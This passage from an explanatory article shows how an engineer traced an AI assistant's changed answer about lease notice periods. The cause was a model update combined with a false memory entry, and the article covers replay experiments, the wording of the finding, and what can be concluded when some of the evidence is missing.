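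If the company also wants to know which other answers the update has made worse, it will have to replay a sample of them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a shortcut, such as the new model's confidence, and found none that worked across its six benchmarks.

### Checking the lease

The old model's answer was "60 days" in 19 of 20 replays, but that is only evidence of what it tends to output. The lease runs for twelve months. Clause 14 requires 60 days' notice from the tenant before leaving at the end of the term, and from the landlord if the lease won't be renewed.

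The engineer also checks whether clause 14 conflicts with the law. Florida Statutes' *Termination of tenancy with specific duration* (2025) allows a fixed-term lease to require between 30 and 60 days' notice from the tenant if the landlord must also give notice within that period. The clause meets both conditions. If it hadn't required notice from the landlord, "60 days" would still have been an accurate reading of the lease, but the tenant would have needed legal advice on whether the clause bound her.

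*Termination of tenancy without specific term* (Florida Statutes, 2025) requires at least 30 days' notice to end a month-to-month tenancy, so the second answer would have suited the brother. Both texts are from the 2025 edition and may have been amended since.

### Wording the finding

Medical researchers have a standard for reporting tests of this kind. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* recommends stating whether an interaction was expected and which comparisons were the main ones. Both are useful here, because a predicted pattern is more convincing than one found afterwards.

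The finding also has to connect the replays to one particular reply. With the entry, the new model says "30 days" 17 times in 20, and without it, 3 times. At least 14 of every 17 such replies therefore depended on the entry, or about 82 per cent. The reply of September 15 was probably one of them, but nobody can be certain. A fair finding might read:

> The assistant changed its answer from 60 days to 30 because of two changes acting together: the model update of September 10 and a false memory entry saved on September 11. Neither had much effect alone. The new model answered "30 days" in 17 of 20 replays with the entry and 3 of 20 without it. The old model did so in 2 of 20 with the entry and 1 of 20 without it. This is strong evidence of a joint effect on this question, although the engineer had not predicted it. The September 15 reply probably needed both changes. The engineer did not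 test other wordings, other tenants' accounts or the live app, and does not know whether the old model would have saved the same entry. The first answer is still correct because clause 14 requires 60 days' notice, so the tenant must give notice by October 1. With the entry corrected, the new model still answered "30 days" in 2 of 20 replays.

### When some of the evidence is missing

| What the investigator can do | The most the finding can claim |
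|---|---|
| Replay all four combinations | The update and the entry together changed the answer |
| Replay only on the new model | The entry changes the answer on the current model; the update's part is unknown |
| Switch memory on and off in the chat product | The answer seems to depend on memory; the entry responsible and any change of model are unconfirmed |
| Read the two transcripts | The answer changed, for unknown reasons |

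Providers retire model versions within 12 to 18 months of general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). If the provider had already retired the old model, the engineer would have only the counts of 3 and 17. The September 8 log couldn't replace the missing replays, because the entry didn't exist then. With the entry, the old model's replies might have included "30 days" 2 times out of 20, or 17 times, in which case the update would have been irrelevant. When a retirement date is close, it makes sense to run the old model's replays first.

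The tenant can't see the context. She can ask the question in several new chats with memory on and several with it off, but a handful may not be enough. Even if an answer appears 85 per cent of the time with one setting and 15 per cent with the other, five chats with each will show it in all five of one and none of the other only about one time in five. A clear difference still wouldn't show which memory entry was responsible. But she can read clause 14 of her lease, so her evidence for the 60-day answer is as good as the engineer's.
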